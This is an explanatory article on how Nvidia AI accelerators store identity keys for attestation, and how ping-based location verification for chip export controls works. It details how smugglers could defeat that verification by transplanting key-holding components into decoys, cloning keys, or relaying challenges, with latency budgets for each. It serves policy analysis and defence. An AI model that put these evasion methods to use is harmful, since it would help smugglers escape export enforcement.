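# Where AI accelerators keep their identity keys, and how each location can be attacked

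## What is an accelerator's identity key, and what does it prove?

An AI accelerator is a processor designed for the large amount of arithmetic that AI models need. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), such as the H100. Each H100 leaves the factory with an identity key, a secret number unique to that chip, which the chip uses to sign messages. Someone can check a signature remotely and learn which chip's key produced it.

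Customers who rent GPUs in other people's data centres use the identity key to check that the hardware is genuine before they send it confidential data. Researchers and legislators have since proposed using it to help enforce US restrictions on exporting advanced accelerators to China, which smugglers evade by buying chips through companies in third countries and shipping them on. An official could request a signature over a network to confirm a chip's identity, and use the reply time to estimate how far away the chip is.

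An accelerator is made of several parts, and its designers can put the key in the silicon that does the calculating, another piece of silicon beside it, a separate security chip, a management computer elsewhere in the server, or a memory chip on the board. The method can fail if the part with the key can work without the part that calculates, because a correct signature may then come from Malaysia while the accelerator trains models in China.

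### Signatures, certificates and challenges

The H100's identity key is one half of a pair. The private key is a large random whole number, d, which should never leave the hardware. The public key is a point on a curve, Q = d × G, the sum of d copies of a fixed, published point G. Computing Q from d takes a fraction of a second, and the scheme's security depends on the difficulty of computing d from Q. To sign a message, the device combines d with a digest of the message. Anyone who has Q can check the signature, and the check fails if even one character of the message has changed.

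A public key doesn't by itself show which device it belongs to, so Nvidia issues a certificate for each chip at manufacture. The certificate is a short file, signed with Nvidia's own key, stating that a given public key belongs to a given chip. Anyone checking a chip (the verifier) needs to know only Nvidia's public key in advance. The verifier uses that key to check the certificate, then uses the public key in the certificate to check the chip. On many devices, the identity key also certifies a second, replaceable key that does the everyday signing. Proof of identity still depends on the identity key, because whoever controls it can certify as many second keys as they like.

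An exchange with an H100 begins when the verifier generates a nonce, a long, single-use random number, and sends it to the server that houses the GPU. The driver, Nvidia's software on the server's CPU, passes the nonce to the GPU. The GPU's firmware, its built-in low-level software, then gathers measurements, which are short digests of the states that matter most for security, such as the code the chip loaded at startup. The H100 has hardware storage for 64 measurements, and later values can extend earlier ones but cannot overwrite them. The firmware puts the nonce and the measurements into a report and signs it, and the driver returns the report with the certificate.

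The verifier then has five checks to make:

1. The certificate carries a valid signature from Nvidia.
2. Nvidia has not revoked the certificate, which the verifier confirms with an online service that Nvidia hosts.
3. The signature on the report fits the public key in the certificate.
4. The nonce in the report is the one the verifier has just sent, which rules out a recording of an older answer.
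5. The measurements match the reference values that Nvidia publishes with each release of its driver and firmware.

Engineers call the signed report an attestation: a statement by a device about its identity and firmware, made in answer to a fresh challenge.

Nobody can recall a certificate that is already in circulation, but its issuer can revoke it, which means declaring it void. If Nvidia learned that someone had extracted a chip's private key, it could revoke the chip's certificate, and verifiers would reject every later signature from that key. This works only if someone discovers the extraction, and a verifier can't detect it from signatures alone because a copied key produces signatures just as valid as the original's.

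After attestation, a GPU rental customer's software sets up an encrypted session with the device that answered, sends its work through that session and gets results back. The customer would therefore soon notice if the responder could not compute. An official who sends a nonce and times the reply receives only the reply, so has no such check.

### From die to server

The smallest relevant unit is the die, a single piece of silicon. The compute die does the accelerator's calculations. A package is a sealed unit containing one or more dies and, in AI accelerators, usually stacks of fast memory. The package sits on a module, a small circuit board with its own power circuits. In the common Nvidia server design, eight modules plug into one large board. The server is the complete machine, which includes that board, network cards, cooling and a motherboard carrying the CPUs. Nvidia also sells the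 H100 as a plug-in card, which serves as both module and board. These levels matter because technicians can separate parts far more easily at some of them than at others.

Several kinds of component can hold keys or vouch for other components:

| Component | What it does | Where it sits |
|---|---|---|
| Root of trust | The hardware whose correct behaviour everyone assumes, and on which every later check depends | In the H100, inside the compute die |
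| External root of trust (eRoT) | Checks and attests the firmware of another component | In a separate chip on the board |
| Secure element | Holds keys and signs with them without revealing them | In a small separate chip on a module or board |
| Trusted Platform Module (TPM) | Holds keys and signs measurements of a computer's boot, following an industry standard | Usually in a chip on the server's motherboard, sometimes inside the CPU |
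| Baseboard management controller (BMC) | Lets administrators manage the server remotely, even when its main processors are off | In a small computer on the motherboard or on a management card |

"Root of trust" refers to a role rather than a part, unlike the other entries. A designer can assign the role to a circuit in the compute die or to a chip several centimetres away, and a remote verifier receives much the same kind of signed report in either case.

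### Timing the answer

Satellite positioning is a poor way to track a chip. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, compares three kinds of location method. GPS is accurate to between 3 and 100 metres, but its signals may not reach the inside of a data centre, and an attacker can fake them with about $200 of equipment. Using nearby phone masts or wireless routers is accurate to between 50 and 500 metres, but it typically requires an added antenna and relies on infrastructure that attackers have manipulated before. Timing how long messages take to travel is accurate only to between 10 and 1,000 kilometres, but that is often enough to tell one country from another. This method probably needs no new hardware and is much harder to fake.

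Ping-based location verification combines this timing with attestation. (A ping is a short message that serves only to measure how long a reply takes.) Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, set out what the chip makers, the regulator and the owners would each have to do, and Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* uses the example of a chip declared to be in Malaysia. Put together, the steps are these:

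1. The chip maker issues a firmware update that lets the chip answer location challenges automatically.
2. The exporter or owner enters the chip's identity and declared location in a central registry.
3. The operator of the scheme sets up landmark servers, trusted machines at known places near the main data-centre hubs.
4. A landmark sends the chip a nonce and starts a clock.
5. The chip signs the nonce with its identity key and sends it back.
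6. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature and certificate.
7. The landmark converts the delay into a maximum distance, since no signal outruns light.
8. The regulator compares that distance with the registry and investigates chips that do not fit.

Accounts differ on which side starts the exchange. Avellar and Grunewald would have the regulator, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), ask exporters or owners to start it, while in Transformer's account the landmark does. IAPS treats the choice as an implementation detail that has some effect on security.

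Only a quick reply is informative. Grunewald told Transformer that officials can use the delay to rule out that the chip is further away than it should be. An owner can add delay, for instance by sending traffic on a roundabout route, but the chip then looks further away than it is and the owner fails the test. Delays that are too short are a more serious problem. Dark fibre, meaning optical cable that its owner keeps off the public internet, carries messages with less congestion and fewer detours, so a scheme calibrated on ordinary internet delays could place a chip much nearer than it is. A limit based on the speed of light alone avoids that error but leaves a larger area where the chip could be. An adversary who takes over a landmark server can also make up the times.

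For export enforcement, the regulator mainly wants to know that the chip is not in a restricted country. IAPS considers this narrower problem close to solved, but counts general geolocation as unfinished research. The costs look modest. Avellar and Grunewald put the firmware work at under $1 million and the landmark network at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, which corresponds to the 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each that Transformer cites. These estimates are not independent of one another, because they all go back to IAPS, whose researchers favour the method. A rudimentary prototype has run on H100s, with landmarks on rented Google servers, and Nvidia is developing its own version.

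The method fails for chips in transit because a chip in a crate cannot respond. A diversion between port and data centre therefore goes undetected until the chip misses its first expected reply. With a registry, that missed reply is itself a lead, and IAPS includes chips that stop reporting among those regulators should look at first.

### What a valid answer leaves open

When a ping succeeds, the signature shows that something with access to the private key processed the nonce. The certificate shows that Nvidia assigned that key to a particular H100 at the factory, and the response time shows that the key holder was within a certain distance of the landmark. None of this proves that the key is still in that H100, or that a working H100 is anywhere near the key. The signed measurements don't prove it either, because anyone who has copied the key can sign any measurements they like.

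A smuggler could exploit this by leaving decoy hardware at the declared location to respond in place of an accelerator running elsewhere. The decoy would need the component that holds the key, a fast enough connection to that component, or a copy of the key.

There is no public case of anyone doing this to an AI accelerator, but a US prosecution suggests how much effort smugglers will put into making it look as if hardware is at its declared address. The Justice Department's March 2026 statement, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, summarises an indictment of three men: Yih-Shyan Liaw, co-founder of a US server manufacturer, Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun, a broker. The statement does not name the manufacturer, but Freifeld (2026), in *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI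 servers*, identifies it as Super Micro.

Prosecutors say the men arranged for a company in Southeast Asia to buy about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use, and that at least $510 million worth went on to China in a few weeks of spring 2025 alone. To satisfy the manufacturer's compliance staff, the men allegedly staged thousands of "dummy" servers, which were non-working replicas, where the real ones should have been, including for an audit in August 2025. Before a later Commerce Department inspection, which *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) dates to December 2025, surveillance cameras allegedly recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto replicas. Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026. *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending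 AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Liaw denies the charges. Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the case.

The replicas could fool inspections that relied on appearance and stickers, but an electronic challenge would have exposed them at once, because a non-working box cannot sign a nonce. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors should screen by serial number and then confirm identity by attestation from a chip that is switched on. This is sound advice, but smugglers could respond by building dummies that contain the accelerator's key. If the key is in a part that comes off the board, they can put that part in the dummy and take the rest of the accelerator. This swap fails if the key is in the compute die and nobody can copy it or forward challenges to it in time, because the smugglers would have to leave the die itself behind.

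### Law and policy

The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill in the US Congress, would make some form of location check a condition of export for advanced AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. The committee's text, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose a "chip security mechanism". The department could choose among several kinds, including periodic on-site audits as well as pings. By November, lawmakers were discussing adding the bill to the annual defence act. On 3 December Senator Tim Scott, whose approval was the last one needed, agreed to add it and two other chip bills, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Congress had not yet released the text of the package, and the bill is not yet law.

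In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could implement them. Nvidia has not confirmed his account.

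The most careful assessment so far is *Tracking AI Chips*, which Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen published in September 2026 at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They judged methods by verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability, and favoured a centralised ping-based system, with physical inspections to follow up the leads it generates. They think this system would make smuggling more expensive, at a "feasible but non-trivial" cost. They also say that location verification has significant shortcomings that have received too little attention. Avellar and Grunewald are more optimistic and rate the effectiveness of pings as high, equal to that of on-site inspection, although they too want to layer several methods.

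For decoys, CSET's caution seems the better approach. If inspectors use pings to decide where to go, a false alarm wastes one visit. A decoy that passes does more damage, because inspectors stop suspecting the smuggled chip and go elsewhere.

The proposals are also vague about where the key should be stored. Avellar and Grunewald's list of ways to evade pings covers the network path and the landmark servers. Their implementation steps have manufacturers store each chip's secret key in "a trusted platform module (TPM) or similar solution". In most servers, a TPM is a separate chip on the motherboard. But James Petrie, a compute security expert at the Future of Life Institute, told Transformer that, according to Nvidia's documentation, the necessary key is already embedded in the processors. The difference matters if a smuggler wants to leave only the key behind, because a TPM on the motherboard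 can stay in place when the accelerator is moved.

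## How can an identity be separated from the compute it vouches for?

A ping involves a key holder, a compute die, the link between them and a verifier. The key holder is whatever hardware stores the identity key and signs with it. In an honest installation, both sit in the same server, and the link is a few centimetres of circuit board or, if the die holds its own key, wiring inside the silicon. The verifier is trying to locate the compute die, but the signature and the timing give only a rough location for the key holder.

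A smuggler can put an identity and the compute it vouches for in different countries by transplant, clone or relay. In a transplant, the smuggler moves the component holding the key into a decoy. In a clone, the smuggler extracts the key and installs a copy in the decoy. In a relay, the decoy has no key, so it forwards each challenge to the real key holder at another location and returns the answer.

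### What each attack takes

| | Transplant | Clone | Relay |
|---|---|---|---|
| What goes to the decoy | The component that holds the key | A copy of the key, a few dozen bytes long | Only messages |
| What stays with the smuggled accelerator | Everything except that component | Everything, including the original key | Everything |
| Does anyone have to open a chip? | No, if the component comes off the board | Depends on how they extract the key | No |
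| Does one success help with the next chip? | Tools and skill carry over, but every chip needs its own transplant | The method may carry over, but every chip has its own key | Yes, one relay can serve any number of chips |
| What might the verifier notice? | A gap in reporting, or changed measurements | A second answer from the same key, if the original ever attests | Extra delay |

A smuggler can carry out a transplant by moving the key holder to a decoy, or by leaving it at the declared address and shipping the rest of the accelerator. Both have the same effect. The gap in reporting can be short or absent, because a technician can do the work between two scheduled pings or before the chip's first one, when nobody yet expects an answer. The key holder will then start up beside different hardware, but a verifier can detect this only if the signed measurements cover that hardware.

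Researchers who study location checks for AI chips worry most about cloned keys. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that an owner who can copy a chip's key to another chip could put that second chip wherever the landmarks expect an answer. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls protection of the private key the main security issue for remote location checks. Attackers don't always have to open the chip to extract its key. The Foreshadow attack, which Ivan Puddu discusses in his doctoral thesis at ETH Zurich, used software to exploit a flaw in Intel processors and obtain their attestation keys.

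Cloning also scales better than transplanting once the extraction method works. A transplanter needs one physical key holder for every missing accelerator, while a cloner can put thousands of keys on one cheap server. The cloner still needs a separate key for each accelerator, because each certificate names a single chip. Some attestation schemes lack this protection, including one that Intel designed for privacy. Its signatures identify only a group of processors, such as a manufacturing batch, so an attacker could use one leaked key to impersonate any processor in the group.

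A relay needs the least skill but the most upkeep, because the smuggled accelerator must be switched on and reachable whenever a landmark sends a challenge. If the accelerator breaks down, challenges to its identity go unanswered, whereas a cloned or transplanted key can still be used to answer them.

### Three conditions for a useful separation

For the smuggler to gain anything, three things have to be true at once:

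1. Something with the key, or with quick enough access to it, answers from the declared place.
2. The compute that the smuggler took away still works.
3. The registry of chips and locations shows no absence and no duplicate.

Moving an accelerator with its key inside keeps the two together and meets only the condition that the compute works. An H100 moved to Shenzhen this way either answers from there, too late to pass, or doesn't answer at all. Pings can detect either case. To avoid detection, a smuggler has to leave a key holder behind, copy the key or relay the challenges.

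The smuggler needs a working accelerator, which mainly limits transplants and clones. After a transplant, the accelerator may not start without the component the smuggler removed. For a clone, the extracted key is valid, but if extracting it destroys the die, there is no working accelerator left to smuggle. A relay avoids both problems because it leaves the accelerator complete.

A registry can miss a cloned key if only one of the two devices holding it ever signs anything, because the registry records only answers. Suppose that an accelerator registered in Malaysia is now in Shenzhen, and that a decoy in Malaysia has a copy of its key. The decoy answers every ping. The owner in Shenzhen blocks the accelerator's traffic to the landmarks, and the accelerator never attests to anyone. The registry's records then show one key answering from one location without a gap.

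The owner gives up little by doing this. Rental customers rely on attestation, but a company that trains its own models on its own chips doesn't need it. The regulator would discover a duplicate only if the accelerator in Shenzhen attested to someone who shared the result.

### How far away can the key be?

Timing limits where the key holder can be, because the challenge and the answer both take time to travel. Let T be the round-trip time that the landmark measures, t the time the device spends on processing, and v the speed of the signal. The signal covers the distance d twice in the time T − t, and any detour only makes the journey longer, so

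d ≤ v(T − t)/2.

Light travels at about 200,000 km per second in optical fibre and 300,000 in a vacuum. Each millisecond of round-trip time therefore allows for 100 km of distance in fibre, or 150 km at the physical limit.

IAPS tried the method on measurements from real data centres, with no allowance for processing time. A message between Tokyo and a landmark in Osaka took 4.665 milliseconds one way, which puts a chip in Tokyo within 933 km of Osaka and so outside China. A message between Shanghai and the same landmark took 24.24 milliseconds, which gives a bound of 4,848 km, too large to rule out China.

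Suppose a smuggler puts a decoy next to a landmark server in Singapore and relays the server's challenges to an accelerator about 2,600 km away in Shenzhen. The nonce's trip there and the signature's trip back add up to 5,200 km, which takes 26 milliseconds in fibre. Even at the speed of light in a vacuum, which no equipment can exceed, the round trip takes just over 17 milliseconds. Real cables don't run straight, so a real relay would take longer. A data centre in the same city should need no more than a few milliseconds plus processing time to answer, so the relay fails if the landmark expects an answer that fast.

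The relay may still succeed if the landmark's time limit has to be looser. Kuala Lumpur is about 300 km from Singapore, so an honest chip there could in principle answer in 3 milliseconds plus processing, but internet traffic takes detours. A regulator who didn't want to accuse honest owners might accept anything up to 30 milliseconds. The smuggler could then put the decoy next to the Singapore landmark instead of in Kuala Lumpur, which would leave enough time for the relay to Shenzhen. A limit of 20 milliseconds would stop a fibre relay, though not an ideal radio or laser link. The less precise the declared location, the more time the regulator has to allow, so an entry that names only a country leaves more room for a relay than one that names a building.

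Regulators will feel pressure to be lenient. When IAPS based its calculations on the speed of light in a vacuum, which no attacker can beat, it found that even chips fairly close to a landmark might often fail to prove where they were, perhaps in more than half of cases.

Uncertainty about t causes the same kind of problem. The verifier can safely subtract only the shortest time the device could take to produce a signature. If the verifier subtracts 30 milliseconds and the device needed only 4, the other 26 are available for the trip to Shenzhen. A slow device is acceptable if its speed is constant and nobody can change it. However, the owner controls the power, the cooling and the workload, and on some devices the clock too. Smart cards, for example, take their clock signal from the card reader, so an attacker who supplies a faster clock gets an earlier answer.

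Even a precise clock is not much use near a border, because a relay across it can add very little delay. The Russian exclave of Kaliningrad is about 100 km from Gdańsk in Poland, so a fibre relay between them adds about a millisecond. IAPS estimates that leasing a dedicated fibre over that distance would cost between $7,800 and $117,000 a month, and one fibre could carry the challenges for a whole data centre.

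Timing doesn't help against transplants or clones, whatever the distance. The key is at the declared place and the answer arrives on time, so the distance bound is correct, but it applies to the decoy. More landmarks or better clocks would only locate the decoy more precisely.

### The cuckoo attack

The idea of relaying messages to deceive someone is older than trusted hardware. *Comparing Distance Bounding Protocols* (2015) traces it to a puzzle that the mathematician John Conway posed in 1976, in which a little girl plays two chess grandmasters at once by post. She sends each one's moves to the other, so she either wins one game or draws both. Cryptographers later applied this trick to identity checks and named it "mafia fraud".

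In 2008 Bryan Parno, then at Carnegie Mellon University, showed that computers with a TPM had the same weakness. In his paper, *Bootstrapping Trust in a “Trusted” Platform*, a user named Alice wants to know whether her PC is free of malware before she types in a password. She requests an attestation from the PC's TPM. Malware on the PC intercepts the request and forwards it to the TPM in another machine, which belongs to the attacker and runs clean software. That TPM returns a valid attestation, and Alice trusts the infected PC. Parno called this a cuckoo attack because the attacker substitutes his own TPM for Alice's, as a cuckoo substitutes its egg for another bird's.

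The maker's certificate doesn't help Alice, since it shows only that the key belongs to a genuine TPM, not that this TPM is the one in her PC. Parno set out the problem in formal logic, with an axiom that if a computer reports that a certain TPM is installed in it, then it is. With malware on the PC, this leads to a contradiction. Alice should trust the attacker's TPM because it appears to be inside her PC, which she has kept physically safe, but she shouldn't trust it because it is also inside the attacker's machine, which nobody has kept safe. Parno concluded that the axiom had to be dropped, and that Alice needed a better reason to believe that a particular TPM was in her PC.

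Parno explained that unplugging the network cable fails as a defence because the attacker has the other TPM and can extract its key. He can then give the key to the malware, which can imitate the TPM without a network connection. Similarly, a chip-tracking defence that only blocks relays would not stop an attacker who has cloned a chip's key.

He also considered timing and rejected it. TPMs of the day took half a second or more to sign, long enough for light to go round the Earth almost four times. The signing time also varied a lot, both on a single TPM and between brands.

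The remedies he did propose give Alice a direct connection to her TPM or an independent way to learn its public key:

- The manufacturer adds a special port that connects an outside device straight to the TPM.
- The manufacturer adds a button that starts a trusted program, which then sets up a secure connection.
- The manufacturer prints a digest of the TPM's public key on the case, as a barcode or a string of characters.
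- The computer's startup software displays the key after a reboot, provided that malware cannot alter that software.
- A trusted third party certifies which TPM is in which machine.

Parno thought the special port would be the most secure but that the industry was unlikely to adopt it. He preferred the printed string among the options manufacturers might realistically deploy.

These remedies suit Alice, who maintains her own PC and wants to know the truth about it. In export enforcement, the person with physical access to the hardware is the suspect. A smuggler can press any button and can move a printed label, as the men in the Super Micro case allegedly did with a hair dryer. The third party is the remedy best suited to export enforcement, and Nvidia's certificates and a location registry can together fill that role. The verifier then knows in advance which key to expect, so a smuggler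 can't use Parno's original attack and substitute a different genuine chip.

The remaining possibility is that the device holding the right key responds from the wrong place. *Catching the Cuckoo* (Fink, Sherman and colleagues, 2011) describes this attack on public kiosks such as voting terminals. The attacker steals the real kiosk, puts an imposter in its place, and has the imposter forward every challenge to the stolen machine. The signature is therefore correct for the public key the user knows. The relay from Singapore to Shenzhen is the same attack, with an accelerator in place of the stolen kiosk and a decoy in place of the imposter.

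### Proving that the key is close by

Fink and colleagues thought Parno had given up on timing too soon. In their protocol, a smart card sends a TPM a long series of challenges and compares the total time with earlier measurements. An imposter escapes detection only if the delay it adds is within the normal variation. Their TPM was no faster than the ones Parno had in mind, taking about 149 seconds for 200 signatures, but its timing was consistent. Using the largest cluster of similar timings, they calculated that an added delay of more than about 0.8 milliseconds over the whole series would be detectable. An imposter would need a connection of 14.8 gigabits per second to stay below that limit.

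The experiment was less conclusive than these figures suggest. The researchers timed the card and the TPM separately and never ran the attack. The timings also fell into several clusters, 4 milliseconds apart for the TPM and 0.6 seconds apart for the smart card, so they expected false alarms. For chip tracking, though, even 0.6 seconds would be tolerable, because a relay from Singapore to Shenzhen adds 26 milliseconds to every challenge, or 5.2 seconds over 200 challenges. Tampering with the device's speed is more worrying. This TPM took about 0.74 seconds per signature, so if a landmark did the timing, a smuggler who made the TPM run 3.5 per cent faster would offset the relay's entire 26-millisecond delay.

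A distance-bounding protocol that Stefan Brands and David Chaum published in the 1990s gets around slow signatures by leaving them out of the timing. The device first picks a series of random bits and commits to them by sending the verifier a sealed version that it can't change later. The verifier then sends its own random bits, one at a time, and the device combines each with its next secret bit and returns the result at once. The verifier times only these exchanges, so t shrinks to the time for one trivial operation. Afterwards the device reveals its secret bits and signs a record of all the messages. A decoy that answers early, without waiting for the real device, has to guess, and its chance of getting n bits right is 1 in 2ⁿ, or about 1 in 18 billion billion for 64 rounds.

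This works against an accelerator's owner only if he cannot read the accelerator's secret bits in advance. Otherwise, he could give them to the decoy, which would then answer on time. The protocol therefore relies on the same secrecy as the identity key does.

*ProximiTEE* (Dhar, Puddu and colleagues, 2018) was the first paper to show by experiment that proximity checks could be reliable for a modern processor. It used Intel's SGX, which lets a processor run a program in an enclave, a protected area that the rest of the computer can't read. A small trusted device plugs into the computer's USB port and exchanges quick challenges with the enclave. Because the enclave is programmable, it and the device can agree on a shared secret beforehand and then use operations much faster than signing.

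In Puddu's thesis, an honest exchange took 185 microseconds on average. A relay to a machine one network hop away took about 264, even though the researchers assumed that the attacker's computations took no time. With repeated measurements, they put the attacker's chance of success at 3.55 × 10⁻³⁴, while honest computers passed more than 99.99999 per cent of the time. The device keeps checking after the first attestation, and unplugging it ends the session.

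*On the Root of Trust Identification Problem* (2020) objects that this relies on a trusted device staying intact in an untrusted place. The objection is serious for smuggling, because the USB device has its own key and can be unplugged, so a smuggler could leave it at the declared address with any computer that passed its test. The paper also argues that distance-bounding protocols tolerate errors of only a few nanoseconds, while the time a root of trust takes to sign varies far more. That is a problem for checking whether a device is in the same room, but a regulator checking whether it is in the same country can tolerate errors of a few milliseconds, about a million times as large.

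Closeness also does not prove that a key holder is inside a particular machine. *Presence attestation* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2017) separates existence (whether a genuine root of trust responded) from residence (whether it is in this device). It establishes residence by having a person check that what the device reports about its surroundings, such as its location or the scene around it, matches what the person can see. An inspector in a data centre could do something similar, but a landmark server could not.

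*PRA-TLS* (Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) relies on a key instead of a clock. Protected programs can derive the key only if they run on the same machine. One program uses it to confirm that evidence from another is local, and evidence from a different machine fails however quickly it arrives. The design assumes that the attacker can't alter the operating system's core after startup, which is hard to justify when the attacker is a smuggler who owns the machine.

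None of these methods deals with clones. Zhang and colleagues exclude physical extraction of keys from their analysis, and Puddu writes that a perfectly emulated enclave would pass any proximity test. To deal with leaked keys, his team started the computer from the trusted USB device, so that an enclave on the real processor could store a fresh secret that the leaked key would not reveal. Doing the same for an accelerator would require someone the regulator trusts to be present.

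## Where do today's AI servers keep their identity keys?

Nvidia's Hopper GPUs (the generation that includes the H100) and the Blackwell GPUs that followed keep their identity keys inside the GPU. A smuggler can't leave such a key in Malaysia without leaving the GPU there too, which rules out a simple transplant but not a clone or a relay. But an AI server contains many other components with their own keys, and some of those keys are in small chips that a technician could remove from the board. A verifier who accepts an answer from one of those chips gets no benefit from the key in the GPU.

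Nvidia has published only parts of its design. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) is one of the most detailed outside accounts. The researchers, from IBM and Ohio State University, combined Nvidia's papers, patents and talks with their own experiments on the H100's driver, and they mark which of their claims are guesses.

### The key in the GPU

The Nvidia white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes a key fused onto the GPU and an on-die root of trust that verifies it. A fuse here is a tiny element of the silicon that the factory sets permanently. Gu and colleagues add that each H100 has a unique key, which Nvidia writes while making the silicon. The white paper puts sophisticated physical attacks out of scope, so it gives no assurance about how well the key would withstand someone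 who opened the package.

Before an H100 can attest, it has to start up through a series of checks. *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller physically the same thing?*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, gives the order, and Gu and colleagues fill in most of the detail:

1. If the board has an external root of trust, that chip starts first. It controls the flash memory that stores the GPU's firmware, and it checks the firmware of the GPU's Foundation Security Processor (FSP). Gu and colleagues identify the chip as Microchip's CEC1736.
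2. The FSP checks the same firmware again, using code that is permanently part of the silicon.
3. The FSP checks and starts the first code for the GPU System Processor (GSP), which manages the GPU's resources. The driver supplies this code.
4. The GSP checks and starts SEC2, a processor for confidential computing, the set of features that protects a customer's data from the server's owner. This happens out of sight inside the GPU, so Gu and colleagues can only infer how the check works.

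The FSP, the GSP and SEC2 are all small processors on the H100 chip, and sources disagree about which of them produces the signed report. In Nvidia's patents, SEC2 produces it and is the only component that can read the identity key. In a 2023 talk at an Nvidia conference, the FSP produces it, and according to a reply in the forum thread, a protected part of the GSP's software signs it. The forum's version seems the most likely, because patents describe designs that a company may never have built, and Gu and colleagues link the GPU's identity certificate to the GSP's startup code.

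The disagreement doesn't affect a transplant, because all three processors are in the same piece of silicon. It matters more to someone looking for a firmware flaw that would expose the key.

### From the fused key to a signed report

An H100's report comes with a chain of five certificates, each used to verify the next: root, model, provisioner, device identity and attestation. The GPU supplies the device identity and attestation certificates, and the driver supplies the rest. The verifier discards the root certificate it receives and uses its own copy, because a compromised driver could supply a false root. This is essential in export enforcement, where the suspect controls the driver.

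The device identity certificate covers the fused key. The GPU uses that key to sign the attestation certificate, which covers a separate attestation key. The GPU derives the attestation key from measurements of the GSP's first code and certain security fuses, so a firmware update that changed that code should also change the attestation key. A location registry would need to record the fused key to keep identifying a GPU after such an update.

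Nvidia can revoke a certificate or put it on hold, which under the general standard for certificates is a suspension that the issuer can lift. *GPU Claims*, Nvidia's list of the findings that its verification software can return, includes a warning for a certificate on hold. A regulator could ask Nvidia to suspend the certificate of a GPU that had missed its pings, then restore it if the GPU turned up, but an owner who never attests wouldn't notice the suspension.

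The list has no entry for location. It gives the results of the verifier's checks, the GPU's model and unique ID, and whether its debugging features are on. The closest it comes to describing the GPU's surroundings is an optional list of the GPU's connections to NVSwitches, the chips that link GPUs in large Nvidia systems. A verifier who knew which switches the GPU should be connected to could perhaps use these connections to notice that someone had moved it.

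Nvidia's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example* gives verifiers the same procedure and claims for Blackwell as for Hopper. The underlying hardware may still differ, and the white paper does not specify which of a Blackwell GPU's two compute dies holds the key.

There is even less evidence for Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. Nvidia lists it among the GPUs that its Fleet Intelligence monitoring service can attest, using certificates stored on the device. This shows that the GPUs can sign, but not where in the package they keep the key.

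### Deriving keys from firmware

The H100's attestation key resembles the keys in DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine), a standard from the Trusted Computing Group, which also publishes the TPM standard. DICE gives each firmware layer its own key, which depends on a secret in the hardware and on the exact firmware the device has loaded.

The device starts with a secret, s₀, that should never leave the hardware. At power-on, it combines s₀ with a digest of the first piece of firmware to make a new secret, s₁. The first piece of firmware then combines s₁ with a digest of the second piece to make s₂:

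s₁ = F(s₀, H(firmware 1))

s₂ = F(s₁, H(firmware 2))

H computes the digest. F is a one-way function, so software that learns s₂ can't compute s₁ or s₀ from it. Each layer generates a key pair from its secret, certifies the next layer's public key, and erases or locks away its secret before it hands over control.

Nvidia's ConnectX-8, a network card, is a useful example because the company has published what each certificate contains. Nvidia's *ConnectX-8 Certificates* numbers them from L1 to L6:

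| Certificate | Where it comes from | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| L1 to L3 | The card's firmware image | The upper part of the chain |
| L4 | Nvidia writes it to protected memory during manufacture | The identity of the individual card |
| L5 | The card generates it at every startup | A digest of the hardware configuration and the first replaceable firmware |
| L6 | The card generates it at every startup | A digest of the firmware that runs afterwards, and the key that signs the measurements |

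We infer that L4 is the first certificate that could identify a single card, because many cards can share a firmware image. The card keeps the L5 and L6 certificates only in temporary memory and regenerates them each time it starts. Nvidia's *BlueField-3 Certificates* describes a chain with the same structure for a network card that has its own processors.

If Nvidia updates only the firmware that runs after startup, the card's L6 key changes, while its L4 and L5 keys stay the same. If an owner instead installs altered firmware and the card accepts it, the L6 certificate will contain a digest that doesn't match Nvidia's reference values. A verifier who compares the two will reject the card.

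DICE also limits what an attacker gains by copying a key. A copied L6 key lets the attacker impersonate one card running one version of its firmware, and it becomes useless once verifiers require a newer version. An attacker who extracts s₀ can calculate the card's keys for every future version, because the firmware digests aren't secret. A clone therefore keeps working after verifiers require newer firmware only if the attacker has extracted the device secret or the long-term identity key.

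The digests describe the card's own hardware and firmware, not the server around it. If someone moves the card to another server, its keys stay the same and its signatures remain valid.

### Six identities and no GPU

Nvidia's GB200 rack systems have Grace CPUs and Blackwell GPUs in compute trays. Separate switch trays contain the NVSwitch chips that connect the GPUs. Nvidia's *Switch System Attestation View* describes six identities in one switch tray, which has no GPU.

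Five of them belong to external roots of trust (eRoTs). One is for the BMC, one for the firmware of the tray's CPU, one for an FPGA (a chip whose circuits can be reconfigured after manufacture), and one for each of two NVSwitches. Each eRoT covers a component with two flash memories for its firmware. The eRoT measures the contents of both memories and its own firmware, then signs the result. The signature therefore shows what is in the flash memory, but it is made with the eRoT's key and does not come from the component that runs the firmware.

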